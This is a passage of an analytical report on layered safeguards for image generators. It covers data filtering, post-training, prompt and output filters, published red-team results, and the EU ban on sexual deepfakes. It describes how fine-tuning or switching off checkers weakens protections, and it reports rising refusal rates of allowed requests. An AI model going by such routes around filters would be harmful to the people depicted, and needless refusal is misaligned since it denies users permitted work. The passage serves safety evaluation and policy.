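OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports the effect of adding a third layer of protection to an image generator. Two layers block prompts and finished images. In the third, the chat model refuses a request before image generation starts. The generator is autoregressive, but a diffusion service could use the same arrangement because all three layers sit outside the part that generates images.

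| Source of the test prompts | Unsafe output, two layers | Unsafe output, three layers | Allowed requests refused, two layers | Allowed requests refused, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers trying to break the rules | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated testing | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals removed about a third of the remaining unsafe output but more than doubled the share of allowed requests that the system refused. On the realistic prompts, the refusals made little difference to either figure. OpenAI doesn't give results for each layer alone, so the correlation between the layers' errors is unknown.

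Adding up separately measured false alarms can also underestimate the total. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from the individual results that their seven safeguards together would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but the combination refused 83%. Four of the safeguards had thresholds set to block only 1% of ordinary instructions, but many of the harmless test requests resembled harmful ones. Some safeguards also changed the prompt or the model's response, so later ones received different input than in the separate tests.

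InGuard steers some risky requests towards safe images, partly to avoid unnecessary refusals. Its developers compared it with a separate prompt filter and output filter on five image models. Safety was about equal, at 97.9% to 98.8% for InGuard and 97.0% to 98.8% for the separate filters. InGuard blocked or visibly altered fewer harmless requests, at 2.6% to 4.5% compared with 9.3% to 10.6%.

The developers chose different thresholds for the two systems, so some of this gap may come from the settings. They also left out requests whose prompts looked risky but whose images were safe. InGuard's prompt classifier flagged 35% to 47% of all requests that would have produced safe images. The system might have steered or blocked many of these, but the reported figures don't count them as harmed.

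### Problems between the stages

Later training can undo earlier protection, as SPQR and *No Safe Dose* found. A jointly designed pipeline would therefore put the last safety step after all the quality training. The extra round of training and testing would slow releases, and the quality team might have to accept a slightly worse model than the one it had finished.

Teams can also tune their stages against different tests. A curation team might count nudity while a post-training team measures seven kinds of harm, and neither result would show how the two stages perform together. Even a single safeguard's results can vary widely between tests. The strongest safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study let 3% of attempts succeed against one family of hostile prompts and 19% against another. A common test should therefore combine several kinds of adversarial prompts with ordinary requests and borderline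 ones, such as the painted bathers. Because every team will gradually tune its work to this test, the developer would have to update it regularly and reserve at least one classifier or group of human raters for testing only.

A strong output filter can make it hard to notice that a model has started producing more unsafe images. Suppose the filter catches 99% of unsafe images and blocks 5% of safe ones. If the model's unsafe rate doubles from 20% to 40%, the unsafe share of the images shown rises only from about 0.3% to 0.7%. A check of 500 displayed images would find about one unsafe image before the change and three or four after, a difference that chance could explain. A check of 500 unfiltered images would find about 100 before and 200 after.

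In published results, a system's final safety score can be a poor guide to how well its earlier stages work. InGuard's steering made 68% of flagged unsafe images safe on the FLUX.2-klein model, but only 30% on HunyuanImage-2.1. The complete system still scored 98.6% and 97.9%, because the other parts blocked most of what remained and blocked requests count as safe. In OpenAI's tests of two versions of GPT-Image-2.5, the version that produced safe images more often (79.4% against 77.0%) also let more unsafe ones reach the user (1.41% against 1.09%). Developers therefore need to measure unsafe output before and after filtering, which means generating and labelling harmful images that users will not see.

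A fault in finished images may come from the training data. Under a joint plan, the developer would adjust the output filter as a temporary repair, record the fault, and correct the data before the next pre-training run. This requires keeping detailed labels and records for years. If the weights are already public, the repair won't reach existing copies.

### Dividing effort between the stages

The invented service could improve the model instead of adding another filter. If it halved the model's unsafe rate from 20% to 10% and kept the original filter, 1.2% of the images shown would be unsafe, and the service would withhold 13.5% of all images. With the old model and two independent filters, 0.3% of the images shown would be unsafe, but the service would withhold 27.6% of all images. The better choice depends on how much harm an unsafe image does compared with a refusal. If the model's weights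 are open, improving the model is the better choice because users can skip the filters.

A developer can compare such options by asking how much harm a little more money or computing time would prevent at each stage, given the protections already in place. With no filter, halving the model's unsafe rate prevents 100 unsafe images in every 1,000 from reaching users. With a filter that catches 90% of unsafe images, the same improvement prevents only 10, so the team responsible for the model may struggle to justify the expense even if its method works well.

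The protections also use computing time at different points. The labelling in *No Safe Dose* took 370 GPU-hours but is done only once. *SafeGuider* (2025), a safeguard that checks and alters prompts, added about 12 seconds to each image, so it would use as much time after some 112,000 images. Decoupled Safety Control added 0.16 seconds per image to SAFREE and would take more than eight million images to reach the same total. The comparison is rough because the researchers used different hardware, but it suggests that a busy service has more reason than a small one to work on the training data.

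Applying the later stages only where needed can save effort. *PromptSafe* (2025) predicts how harmful each prompt is and sets the strength of its safeguard accordingly, so it interferes less with harmless requests. SafeGuider checks the prompt and changes it only if it looks unsafe. In its developers' tests, the checking step alone wrongly rejected 0.15% of harmless prompts. The altering step alone rejected none, but it changed every prompt, and the images matched the text slightly less well than with both steps together. When InGuard's check during generation stops a request, it saves at least half of the denoising steps.

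These methods depend heavily on the initial risk score. If the classifier wrongly rates a prompt as harmless, the later safeguard may be weak or absent. InGuard reduces this risk by checking every image it starts to generate, including those from prompts rated harmless.

### Evidence from language models

The closest detailed test of combining filtered training data with later safeguards used language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about biology that could be used in weapons. They used multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge to measure what the models had learned.

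The filter began with a list of suspicious terms. The strict version removed every document in the main training stage that contained at least two of them, or 8.4% of the total. In a shorter final stage, a milder version passed the suspicious documents to a classifier and restored those it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

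The filtering also withstood attempts to teach the models the missing knowledge. It remained effective through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text.

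The filtered models still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking made it much harder for the models to use such passages, so the two methods covered different weaknesses. Combining them gave the best overall protection, but it still failed when the team both trained the models further and supplied the relevant text.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained some of the filtered models on documents containing false information about the subject, hoping to make the real knowledge harder to recover. This gave no convincing benefit and often raised the models' scores on the questions. The researchers suspect that the models still learned enough about the subject from the false documents to guess well.

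It is doubtful that the resistance to further training carries over to images. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, and less well for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. An image model may be able to assemble a violent scene from ordinary parts. In *No Safe Dose*, harmless fine-tuning also eroded the benefit of filtering, which it did not do in the filtered language models. A particular private person's appearance may more closely resemble precise knowledge, since a model can't work it out from pictures of other people, but no test has yet shown that filtering protects such people as durably as it keeps precise knowledge out of language models.

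Unsafe pictures for retraining an image model are also far easier to find than good data on dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues expect the difficulty of obtaining such data to limit attempts to restore dangerous biological knowledge to a model, and note that the harmless stand-in dataset and its questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

The weakness to supplied information probably does carry over to image generators, because many accept uploaded pictures, and filtering the training data doesn't remove what those pictures contain. OpenAI warns in its addendum that, without safety controls, GPT-4o's image generator could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them. At launch, OpenAI didn't let users edit uploaded photorealistic images of children. A developer who has filtered the training data would still need a similar rule, or a classifier for uploads.

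### What a full test would require

A limited search of preprints in October 2026 found no diffusion experiment that switched protections at three or more stages on and off. InGuard's developers compared complete systems and acknowledge that they can't say how much each part contributed. Chen and colleagues include dataset cleaning, fine-tuning, guidance and Stable Diffusion's safety checker in one classification, but their main comparison tests methods one at a time. *No Safe Dose* tests combinations of only two components, the training data and the text encoder. For language models, *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier surveys mostly covered only some of the stages. It covers all of them, drawing on more than 900 papers, but doesn't test the safeguards in combination.

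A basic experiment would test all eight combinations of data curation, post-training and output filtering, with each switched on or off. It would need only four models, because researchers can run the output filter on saved images. They would pre-train one model on the original data and one on the curated data, then apply post-training to a copy of each.

Each version would also need repeated training runs, because the random starting point alone made a large difference in *No Safe Dose*. Five per version would mean ten pre-training runs, which would take about 1,200 GPU-hours at the scale of that study. Labelling the data would take another 370, and post-training and generating the test images would take some more.

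## Which developers already work on every stage?

OpenAI and Black Forest Labs both describe safety work at nearly every stage, from choosing the training data to monitoring how people use the finished system. OpenAI offers its image generator only as a hosted service, so it keeps control throughout. Black Forest Labs also publishes model weights. Users who run those weights themselves can remove the other safeguards, so the company has to build more of the protection into the weights. Both companies report low rates of unsafe output or large reductions in it, but neither shows how much its data filter contributed.

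### ChatGPT Images 2.5, a hosted service

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes the safeguards around the company's current image generator. Neither this card nor the one for version 2.0 states whether the generator is a diffusion model, and GPT-4o's image generator was autoregressive. The comparison here can therefore show how a company arranges safeguards across its pipeline, but not how well a training method works on a diffusion model.

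OpenAI filters the training data with safety classifiers meant to reduce harmful or sensitive material, such as sexual content involving minors. Other filters reduce personal information. The card doesn't give the share of images removed or compare models trained with and without the filters.

When a user asks for a picture, a language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policy and can refuse it. If the request passes, a separate monitor checks all the text and images going into the generator. The system also checks an uploaded photograph together with the instruction to edit it, because each may look harmless alone. The same monitor then checks the finished picture and can withhold it.

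OpenAI tested the complete system with prompts designed to produce violations. The table gives the results for one of the two versions, called Sunburst.

| Type of prompt | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
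| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The last column depends on very few images. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts, with 20 safe images, 172 blocks and one unsafe image shown. Those for extremism are consistent with just 39 prompts. OpenAI found no statistically significant change from version 2.0 in the share of unsafe images shown for any type of prompt.

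The system did worst on wrongdoing. The percentages for that category match 245 prompts, with 25 blocks and seven unsafe images shown, so the system stopped 25 of the 32 attempts that didn't end in a safe image. For sexual content, it stopped 172 of 173. This fits tests showing that image classifiers do best on harms visible in the picture itself.

The table doesn't show which layer blocked the requests, because one column covers every kind of block. The language model may have refused all 172 sexual requests before the generator started, or the generator may have produced 172 explicit pictures that the monitor then withheld. In the second case, the data filter and the generator's training would have achieved very little, and the service would depend entirely on the monitor. The column also counts every blocked request as an unsafe generation, although a request refused in advance produces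 no image and might have produced a safe one if it had gone through.

Safe images are just as hard to attribute to one stage. The generator may produce a harmless image because the data filter left few harmful examples to learn from, because later training taught it to reinterpret the request, or because the prompt was unlikely to produce a harmful image anyway.

OpenAI's test also contains no ordinary requests. For GPT-4o, the company reported how many allowed requests the system refused, but the cards for versions 2.0 and 2.5 don't include that figure. Readers therefore can't tell whether the newer systems block more requests like the one for painted bathers.

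### What each filter caught in version 2.0

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports results for the prompt filter and the image filter separately. OpenAI generated images from adversarial prompts and had an AI grader judge the safety of each image ten times. For each image the grader rated unsafe by consensus, OpenAI checked whether the prompt filter would have caught the request and whether the image filter would have caught the image.

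OpenAI did this for two modes. In thinking mode, a reasoning model plans the image before the generator draws it, and the company has trained that reasoning model to turn unsafe requests into safe ones.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe before filtering | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Unsafe images caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
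| Unsafe images caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Unsafe images caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe images missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

These counts show how much the two filters' mistakes overlap. In standard mode, the image filter missed 87 of the 685 unsafe images and the prompt filter missed 156. If their misses were independent, about 20 images would have got past both filters. The actual number was 27, a correlation of about 0.08. In thinking mode, the expected number was 56 and the actual number was 58, a correlation of about 0.02.

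Both values are far below the average of 0.585 that Alotaibi and Ahmed found among language-model safeguards, probably because one filter checks text and the other checks images. The low values are good evidence that a service able to run two filters should place one before generation and one after. But the grader is also an AI model. If it misses the same kinds of image as OpenAI's filters, those images are not counted, and the filters look more accurate and more independent than they are.

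Thinking mode cut the share of unsafe images before filtering by 70% compared with standard mode, but the share of all images that were unsafe and got past both filters barely changed. That share was 0.84%, but it would have been only about 0.26% if the filters had caught the same proportion of unsafe images as in standard mode.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the filters caught a smaller proportion. The reasoning model may have avoided the obvious violations, which the filters would have caught anyway, but still produced the ambiguous ones. Training and filtering would then have failed on the same difficult cases. Repeated prompts may also have lowered the proportion. OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts more than once in thinking mode to collect enough unsafe images, so a few difficult prompts could account for many of the 58.

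Thinking mode's extra safety still helps if a filter fails. With both filters off, standard mode would have shown an unsafe image for about one in five adversarial prompts, and thinking mode for one in fifteen.

Results from different cards aren't comparable. The 2.0 card implies that 0.87% of standard-mode images were unsafe and undetected, while the 2.5 card gives a baseline of 1.64% for version 2.0. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grading or the filters between the two tests.

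### FLUX.2, an open-weight release

Black Forest Labs has released five FLUX.2 models with open weights. The largest, FLUX.2 [dev], has 32 billion parameters. The other four, called [klein], have 4 or 9 billion parameters each and are meant for people who want to run a model on their own computer. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company tried to keep people from using its models to make non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

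Black Forest Labs began with the training data, removing known abuse material with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation, a nonprofit that works against online abuse. It also filtered out several categories of lawful nudity and pornography because, as Thorn explains, a model could combine lawful elements into an unlawful picture.

After pre-training, the company fine-tuned the models several times to suppress certain concepts. The fine-tuning covered text prompts and requests to edit uploaded photographs, whose contents a training-data filter can't remove.

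Black Forest Labs commissioned an outside firm, Cinder, to test early, intermediate and final versions of the models. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some with uploaded images, and people labelled the results. They called an image potentially non-consensual if, for example, it showed someone undressed but still identifiable. According to *FLUX.2-dev*, Black Forest Labs' model card for the largest version, the company used the findings for further fine-tuning and then ordered a final test before deciding on the release.

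The company reports that post-training cut vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the models. It also says its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

The 77% to 98% range is useful because it measures the effect of post-training separately. The company filtered its data before pre-training, so the earlier versions should already have had any benefit from filtering. A reduction of this size seems plausible because ESD removed 78% of detected nudity from an older FLUX model in Ziv and Sharif's test, though that test covered a different harm.

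However, Black Forest Labs published each model's rate only relative to that of the most vulnerable model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so the figures don't show how often any model fails. A tenfold gap could mean that one model fails on 5% of the prompts and another on 50%, or that they fail on 0.5% and 5%. Those would be very different risks for a model with hundreds of thousands of downloads a month.

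The comparison also favours FLUX.2, even if Cinder did its work impartially. Black Forest Labs, unlike the other developers, could adjust its models in response to Cinder's earlier tests. If the final prompts resembled the earlier ones, part of the gap reflects those adjustments. Cinder also used different attacks on models that accept only text than on models that can edit photographs.

The company doesn't report how often the models now fail on harmless requests. It cites FLUX.2's high ranking for general image quality as evidence that little was lost. That ranking would not show whether a model trained to avoid undressed people also has trouble with swimwear, as SalUn had trouble with feet and bellies.

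Black Forest Labs reports that the [klein] series had the fewest vulnerabilities of all, even though it includes two models distilled to run in a few steps. Ziv and Sharif's tests of distilled models would suggest a worse result. Cinder tested the [klein] models before, during and after fine-tuning and distillation, so Black Forest Labs had the chance to find and repair any damage. It hasn't published the rate at each stage, which would have shown whether distillation caused damage.

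### Filters that only a licence requires

Black Forest Labs supplies prompt and image filters with the FLUX.2 weights. The non-commercial licence for the [dev] and 9-billion-parameter [klein] models makes using filters a condition. *FLUX.2-klein-9B / LICENSE.md* requires users to either run content filters or have the images reviewed before distributing them. The company says it may contact known operators of [dev] at random to check.

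Such a rule can influence a business that wants to stay within its licence, but it does little to restrain someone who generates images in private, whom the company can't identify. As worded, the option to review images applies only when somebody shares or displays them.

The two smallest models don't have even that condition, because they come under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with no rule about filters. The model card for one of them, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, only encourages filtering. It also lists forbidden uses, including non-consensual intimate imagery, but states that nothing in it changes the licence. For these models the protection in the weights matters most. Black Forest Labs expects the [klein] series to be the most widely used on personal computers.

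The company advertises the same 4-billion-parameter base model as ideal for fine-tuning. It acknowledges that the tests couldn't measure resistance to deliberate modification, including by fine-tuning, but expects its safeguards to make modification harder than with other models. Nobody has published evidence on whether this is true of FLUX.2. Harmless fine-tuning weakened other models' safeguards in SPQR and *No Safe Dose*, so a user could weaken FLUX.2's without trying to.

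After release, Black Forest Labs looks for misuse, asks websites to remove offending models and services, and can ban users of its own hosted service. The removal requests work only if the websites comply. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that after Civitai's May 2025 ban on models made to imitate real people, users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

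Black Forest Labs' hosted service is easier to protect. The company runs several filters there on prompts, uploads and finished images, including some from Microsoft and the moderation company Hive. Business customers can adjust the filters for categories such as gore. Further tests with Cinder suggested that ordinary moderation of this kind would stop nearly all the remaining violations, but the company gives no figures for these tests.

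### What is known about FLUX 3

In July 2026 Black Forest Labs announced a successor, FLUX 3, which learns from images, video and audio together (*FLUX 3*, 2026). At first the company offered only early access and, according to VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3*, hadn't released downloadable weights. That gave it some time to observe use before an open release, though it hasn't described the delay as a safety measure.

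Black Forest Labs released the open weights on 15 October with *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), an image model with 5.6 billion parameters. It can run on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory and combine up to ten reference images. The company again provides a base version for fine-tuning, with support for LoRA training from launch.

There is much less evidence about FLUX 3's safety. Black Forest Labs says the model went through internal misuse tests and an independent safety assessment, according to kv.by's Russian-language news report *Немецкая компания Black Forest Labs представила ИИ-модель FLUX 3 Image Klein*. The company's training-data summary, published under EU law as *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), mentions safety filtering only in general terms. A limited search in October 2026 found no test results for FLUX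 3 comparable to those for FLUX.2. The FLUX.2 results can't replace them because FLUX 3 has different training data and more ways to use uploaded pictures.

### Stable Diffusion before and after its data filter

Stability AI released the open-weight model Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a safety checker. Kamachee and colleagues argue that none of these was a substantial barrier. The company couldn't enforce the terms on people running the model privately, and those people could switch off the checker.

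Stable Diffusion 1.x learned from the kind of sexual content its safety checker was meant to block. Its training data came from LAION-5B, a web collection that contained a substantial amount of pornography and, as researchers later discovered, some child sexual abuse material. Stability AI didn't report any tests for non-consensual intimate imagery. Within months, other people had produced versions specialised in sexual content, along with tools that let users target private individuals as well as celebrities.

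OpenAI had taken the opposite approach with DALL·E 2 a few months earlier. It filtered the training data, prompts and outputs, and didn't release the weights. Researchers still got some sexual images out of the system, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make intimate images of specific individuals. Because OpenAI applied these measures together, we can't tell from a comparison with Stable Diffusion whether the filters or the closed weights mattered more.

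Stability AI removed adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, using a filter supplied by LAION, the organisation behind the dataset. Many users complained and stayed with the older versions. The next major version, SDXL, followed in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues think the company had resumed training on sexual images by then, though SDXL's technical report doesn't discuss this.

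They counted what people had uploaded to Civitai for each generation. The third row of the table is a calculation from the first two.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted models tagged as sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Tagged models for each untagged one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Untagged models | about 76,000 | about 930 | about 28,000 |
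| Images found with three explicit search terms | over 179,000 | 128 | over 300,000 |

From version 1.x to 2.x, the number of tagged models fell by a factor of about 200, and the number of untagged models fell by a factor of about 80. Most of the drop in tagged models therefore reflects the fact that few people adapted version 2.x for any purpose. The ratio of tagged to untagged models still fell, but only by a factor of about 2.5.

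How much the filter achieved depends on why people avoided version 2.x. Some users wrote that they had abandoned it because it couldn't produce sexual images, which would make the filter partly responsible for the general drop. Others also complained that it reproduced celebrities and artists' styles poorly, which removing adult content wouldn't obviously explain.

### Why the evidence is correlational

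Kamachee and colleagues call their finding a strong association and acknowledge that changes in the model's architecture or users' preferences may have contributed. Stability AI changed several things between versions, which *No Safe Dose* avoided doing, and nobody assigned users to a version.

SDXL is weaker evidence that dropping a filter increases misuse than the table suggests. Stability AI didn't document how it handled sexual images in SDXL's data, so Kamachee and colleagues infer partly from the model's later use that the company had dropped its filter. That use can't also be independent evidence that dropping a filter increases misuse.

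The counts have limits too. They come from one website, which is popular for sexual content, and a picture that matches all three search terms may count three times. The counts include lawful images of imaginary adults along with images of real people who never consented. Kamachee and colleagues assume that the numbers of both kinds rise and fall together.

Their survey of ten families of open-weight video generators gives a less clear result. For each family, they recorded which safeguards the developer had reported and compared the family's share of search results in three sexual Reddit forums with its share in three general ones. Five of the ten families appear here.

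| Video model | Safeguards reported | Share of results in sexual forums | Share in general forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | Data filtering, in one sentence | 40.1% | 15.8% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Licence terms | 45.5% | 24.0% |
| CogVideoX | Data filtering and tests, details not given | 0.6% | 7.9% |
| Cosmos | Misuse tests and licence terms | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| Mochi 1 | None | 0.2% | 4.4% |

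Alibaba reported filtering all of Wan's training data, yet people used the model disproportionately for sexual content. Mochi's developer reported nothing, and people used Mochi for almost no sexual content. So public statements about safeguards didn't predict misuse. The filters may have differed in strength, or users may have preferred the models that produced the best video.

Better records would help separate these explanations. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply. They state that they could not directly analyse the link between safeguards and harm because of the lack of reporting. None of the ten reported testing its model after fine-tuning, although fine-tuned versions account for much of the misuse.

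They also address the objection that one careful developer achieves little while less careful ones keep releasing models. They argue that even a partial barrier prevents harm, because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare such barriers to measures against online piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14% even though determined users could still find the files.

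The Stable Diffusion case supports the objection more than they acknowledge. Version 2.0 was less useful for making sexual images, but people could keep using version 1.5, and the counts don't show whether total abuse fell. Black Forest Labs' own comparison suggests that someone whose request FLUX.2 refuses could also find a more compliant open model. Avoiding the safeguards would be harder if the safer models became clearly better than the alternatives, or if several leading developers adopted similar safeguards at once.

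A closed model doesn't guarantee protection against misuse. Kamachee and colleagues note that in early 2026 people used the image editor in xAI's Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people, at a peak rate of 7,751 an hour. xAI hosted the system and could have blocked these requests from the start.

### Policy, objective and test

The three meanings of "unified" give these companies different results.

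| System | Shared policy | Shared objective | Shared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 | Yes for requests and images, unclear for training data | None reported | Yes for the complete system, but only on adversarial prompts |
| FLUX.2 | Yes for two kinds of harm | None reported | Yes up to release, but not after modification |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | No | None reported | None reported for intimate imagery |
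| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Partly, after the data filter | None reported | Not known |

Black Forest Labs applies its policy most consistently. It addresses the same two harms in its data filter, fine-tuning, tests and requests to remove misused models. Its rule is stricter for training data, from which it also removes lawful nudity, but it has explained why. By contrast, the safety checker in Stable Diffusion 1.x was meant to block the kind of sexual images that the model had learned to make from its training data.

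OpenAI's policy covers many more harms, and adapting one of its text rules to images took work. For version 2.0, an expert found that a few generated images, such as diagrams, were accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous biological substances. OpenAI already had a policy on this for text, but wrote a separate version for images and applied it to both inputs and outputs.

An earlier attempt to reuse one stage's decisions in another produced many wrong labels. While building an image filter for DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI first labelled the training pictures according to whether a text filter had flagged their prompts, but flagged prompts often produced acceptable pictures. The company corrected the labels with another image classifier and a sample checked by hand. It also added examples in which only a small area was offensive, and made the filter examine several parts of each picture.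 On 64 difficult images, detection rose from 1.6% to 78.1%.

DALL·E 3 also came closest to a shared objective, because one classifier's score controlled both guidance and output filtering. When the filter flagged a suggestive picture, the service ran the prompt again and used the same classifier to steer the diffusion sampler away from such images. OpenAI reported that the launch version produced suggestive pictures 0.7% of the time on harmless prompts chosen because they might lead to such pictures. It gave no earlier rate for comparison, and the launch version also had other new safeguards.

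If both stages use the same classifier, they can make the same mistake. OpenAI's card doesn't report checking the steered pictures with a different classifier, and its cards for versions 2.0 and 2.5 don't mention steering.

OpenAI and Black Forest Labs each have part of a shared test. OpenAI measures what reaches the user across all its policy categories, and in version 2.0 it also counted what each filter would have caught. Black Forest Labs ran the same kind of test on successive versions of its models, so it could see the effect of training and decide whether to do more before release. Neither test varies the training data, and neither company publishes how often harmless requests are refused or spoiled. For FLUX.2, the most useful addition would be to fine-tune each released model on ordinary pictures and repeat Cinder's test, because Black Forest Labs invites users to do such fine-tuning.

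## What do laws and voluntary codes require at each stage?

The EU now bans image generators that lack adequate safeguards against two kinds of sexual imagery, but it lets developers choose which stages to protect. It also requires developers to publish a summary of a model's training data, though the summary doesn't have to include how well their filters worked. Voluntary codes give more detailed advice for each stage, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

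### The EU ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. One concerns realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material, including synthetic material.

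The rules differ for providers, who put an AI system on the market, and deployers, who use one. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A provider breaks it by releasing a system intended for that purpose, whatever filters it has. For a general image generator, the ban does depend on safety measures. Releasing one is illegal only if all of these conditions hold:

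- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the forbidden material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result.
- A user can get that result without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that result and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The law does not require safeguards at any particular stage. Recital 12, in the law's explanatory introduction, lists measures that a provider could use: data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, output filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and a procedure for acting on complaints. These cover every stage from the training data to monitoring after release. The duty to correct misuse is the closest to a fixed requirement, and a provider can't meet it through work done before release alone.

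Under Recital 12, "adequate" measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This is looser than the article's own standard, "reliably prevent", and neither sets a numerical threshold. The reductions that Black Forest Labs reports for FLUX.2 might be sufficient, but a regulator would also need to know how often the released models still fail.

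Official guidance may settle some of this. The European Commission has published draft guidelines and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban therefore took effect before companies had final guidelines to follow.

### What the ban leaves out

The ban on intimate imagery is much narrower than most safety policies that researchers test. A nude in an old-master style that shows nobody identifiable is legal, so a service that blocks such images is applying its own rule. The ban covers a realistic nude of a real colleague, even in an impossible setting, because recital 12 defines realism by how the person looks and not by the scene. It doesn't cover changing the background of an existing intimate photograph, as long as the edit doesn't expose more of the body or change the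 sexual activity shown.

The ban also doesn't cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people if the pictures don't reveal intimate parts. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises Politico's reporting, lists fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini among the Grok images that caused the outrage behind the ban. But many bikini pictures would probably still be legal under the ban. A developer who trained a model only to meet the legal definition could leave victims of such pictures unprotected.

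Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Such a company with a turnover of €10 million would therefore face a maximum fine of €700,000.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, which has started unevenly. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible, according to the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators the AI Act requires. The law professor Philipp Hacker, quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the ban at least to make large companies think harder about safeguards. Large companies do seem more likely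 to respond early, since they have more to lose from a fine than an anonymous website outside the EU.

### How the ban applies to open weights

The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other duties but not from its prohibitions. It is unclear, though, how far the new ban applies when a company publishes only a model's weights. The ban covers AI *systems*, and under the original Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. A company could therefore argue that weights alone aren't a system. But recital 12 mentions open-source releases in discussing how providers should correct misuse, which suggests that lawmakers expected the ban to apply to at least some of them.

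In *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief from October 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues recommend that the new rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had their biography or portrait placed next to a link to an "undressing" tool. The audit doesn't identify the models behind the images, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from open-weight models.

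The phrase "significant technical modification" will matter most. Switching off a bundled safety checker is surely not significant, so a provider of open weights can't rely on one. Fine-tuning is harder to classify, because it is a normal use of open weights and can weaken safeguards even when the training images are harmless. If ordinary fine-tuning doesn't count as significant, providers would have to show that their protections survive it. Otherwise, a model could meet the standard even if ordinary fine-tuning removes much of its protection.

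The people who make the images may also fall outside the AI Act. Its definition of a deployer excludes anyone acting in a purely personal capacity, so criminal law has to cover private individuals who generate them at home. Before the amendment passed, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies automated systems, noted that national rules on digital sexualised violence still varied widely. It wanted the AI Act to hold providers and deployers responsible as well. Holding them responsible closes a gap for companies, but a private user's liability still depends on the country.

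### What the training-data summary reveals

At the data stage, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. Black Forest Labs completed one for FLUX 3, which went on the EU market on 16 July 2026.

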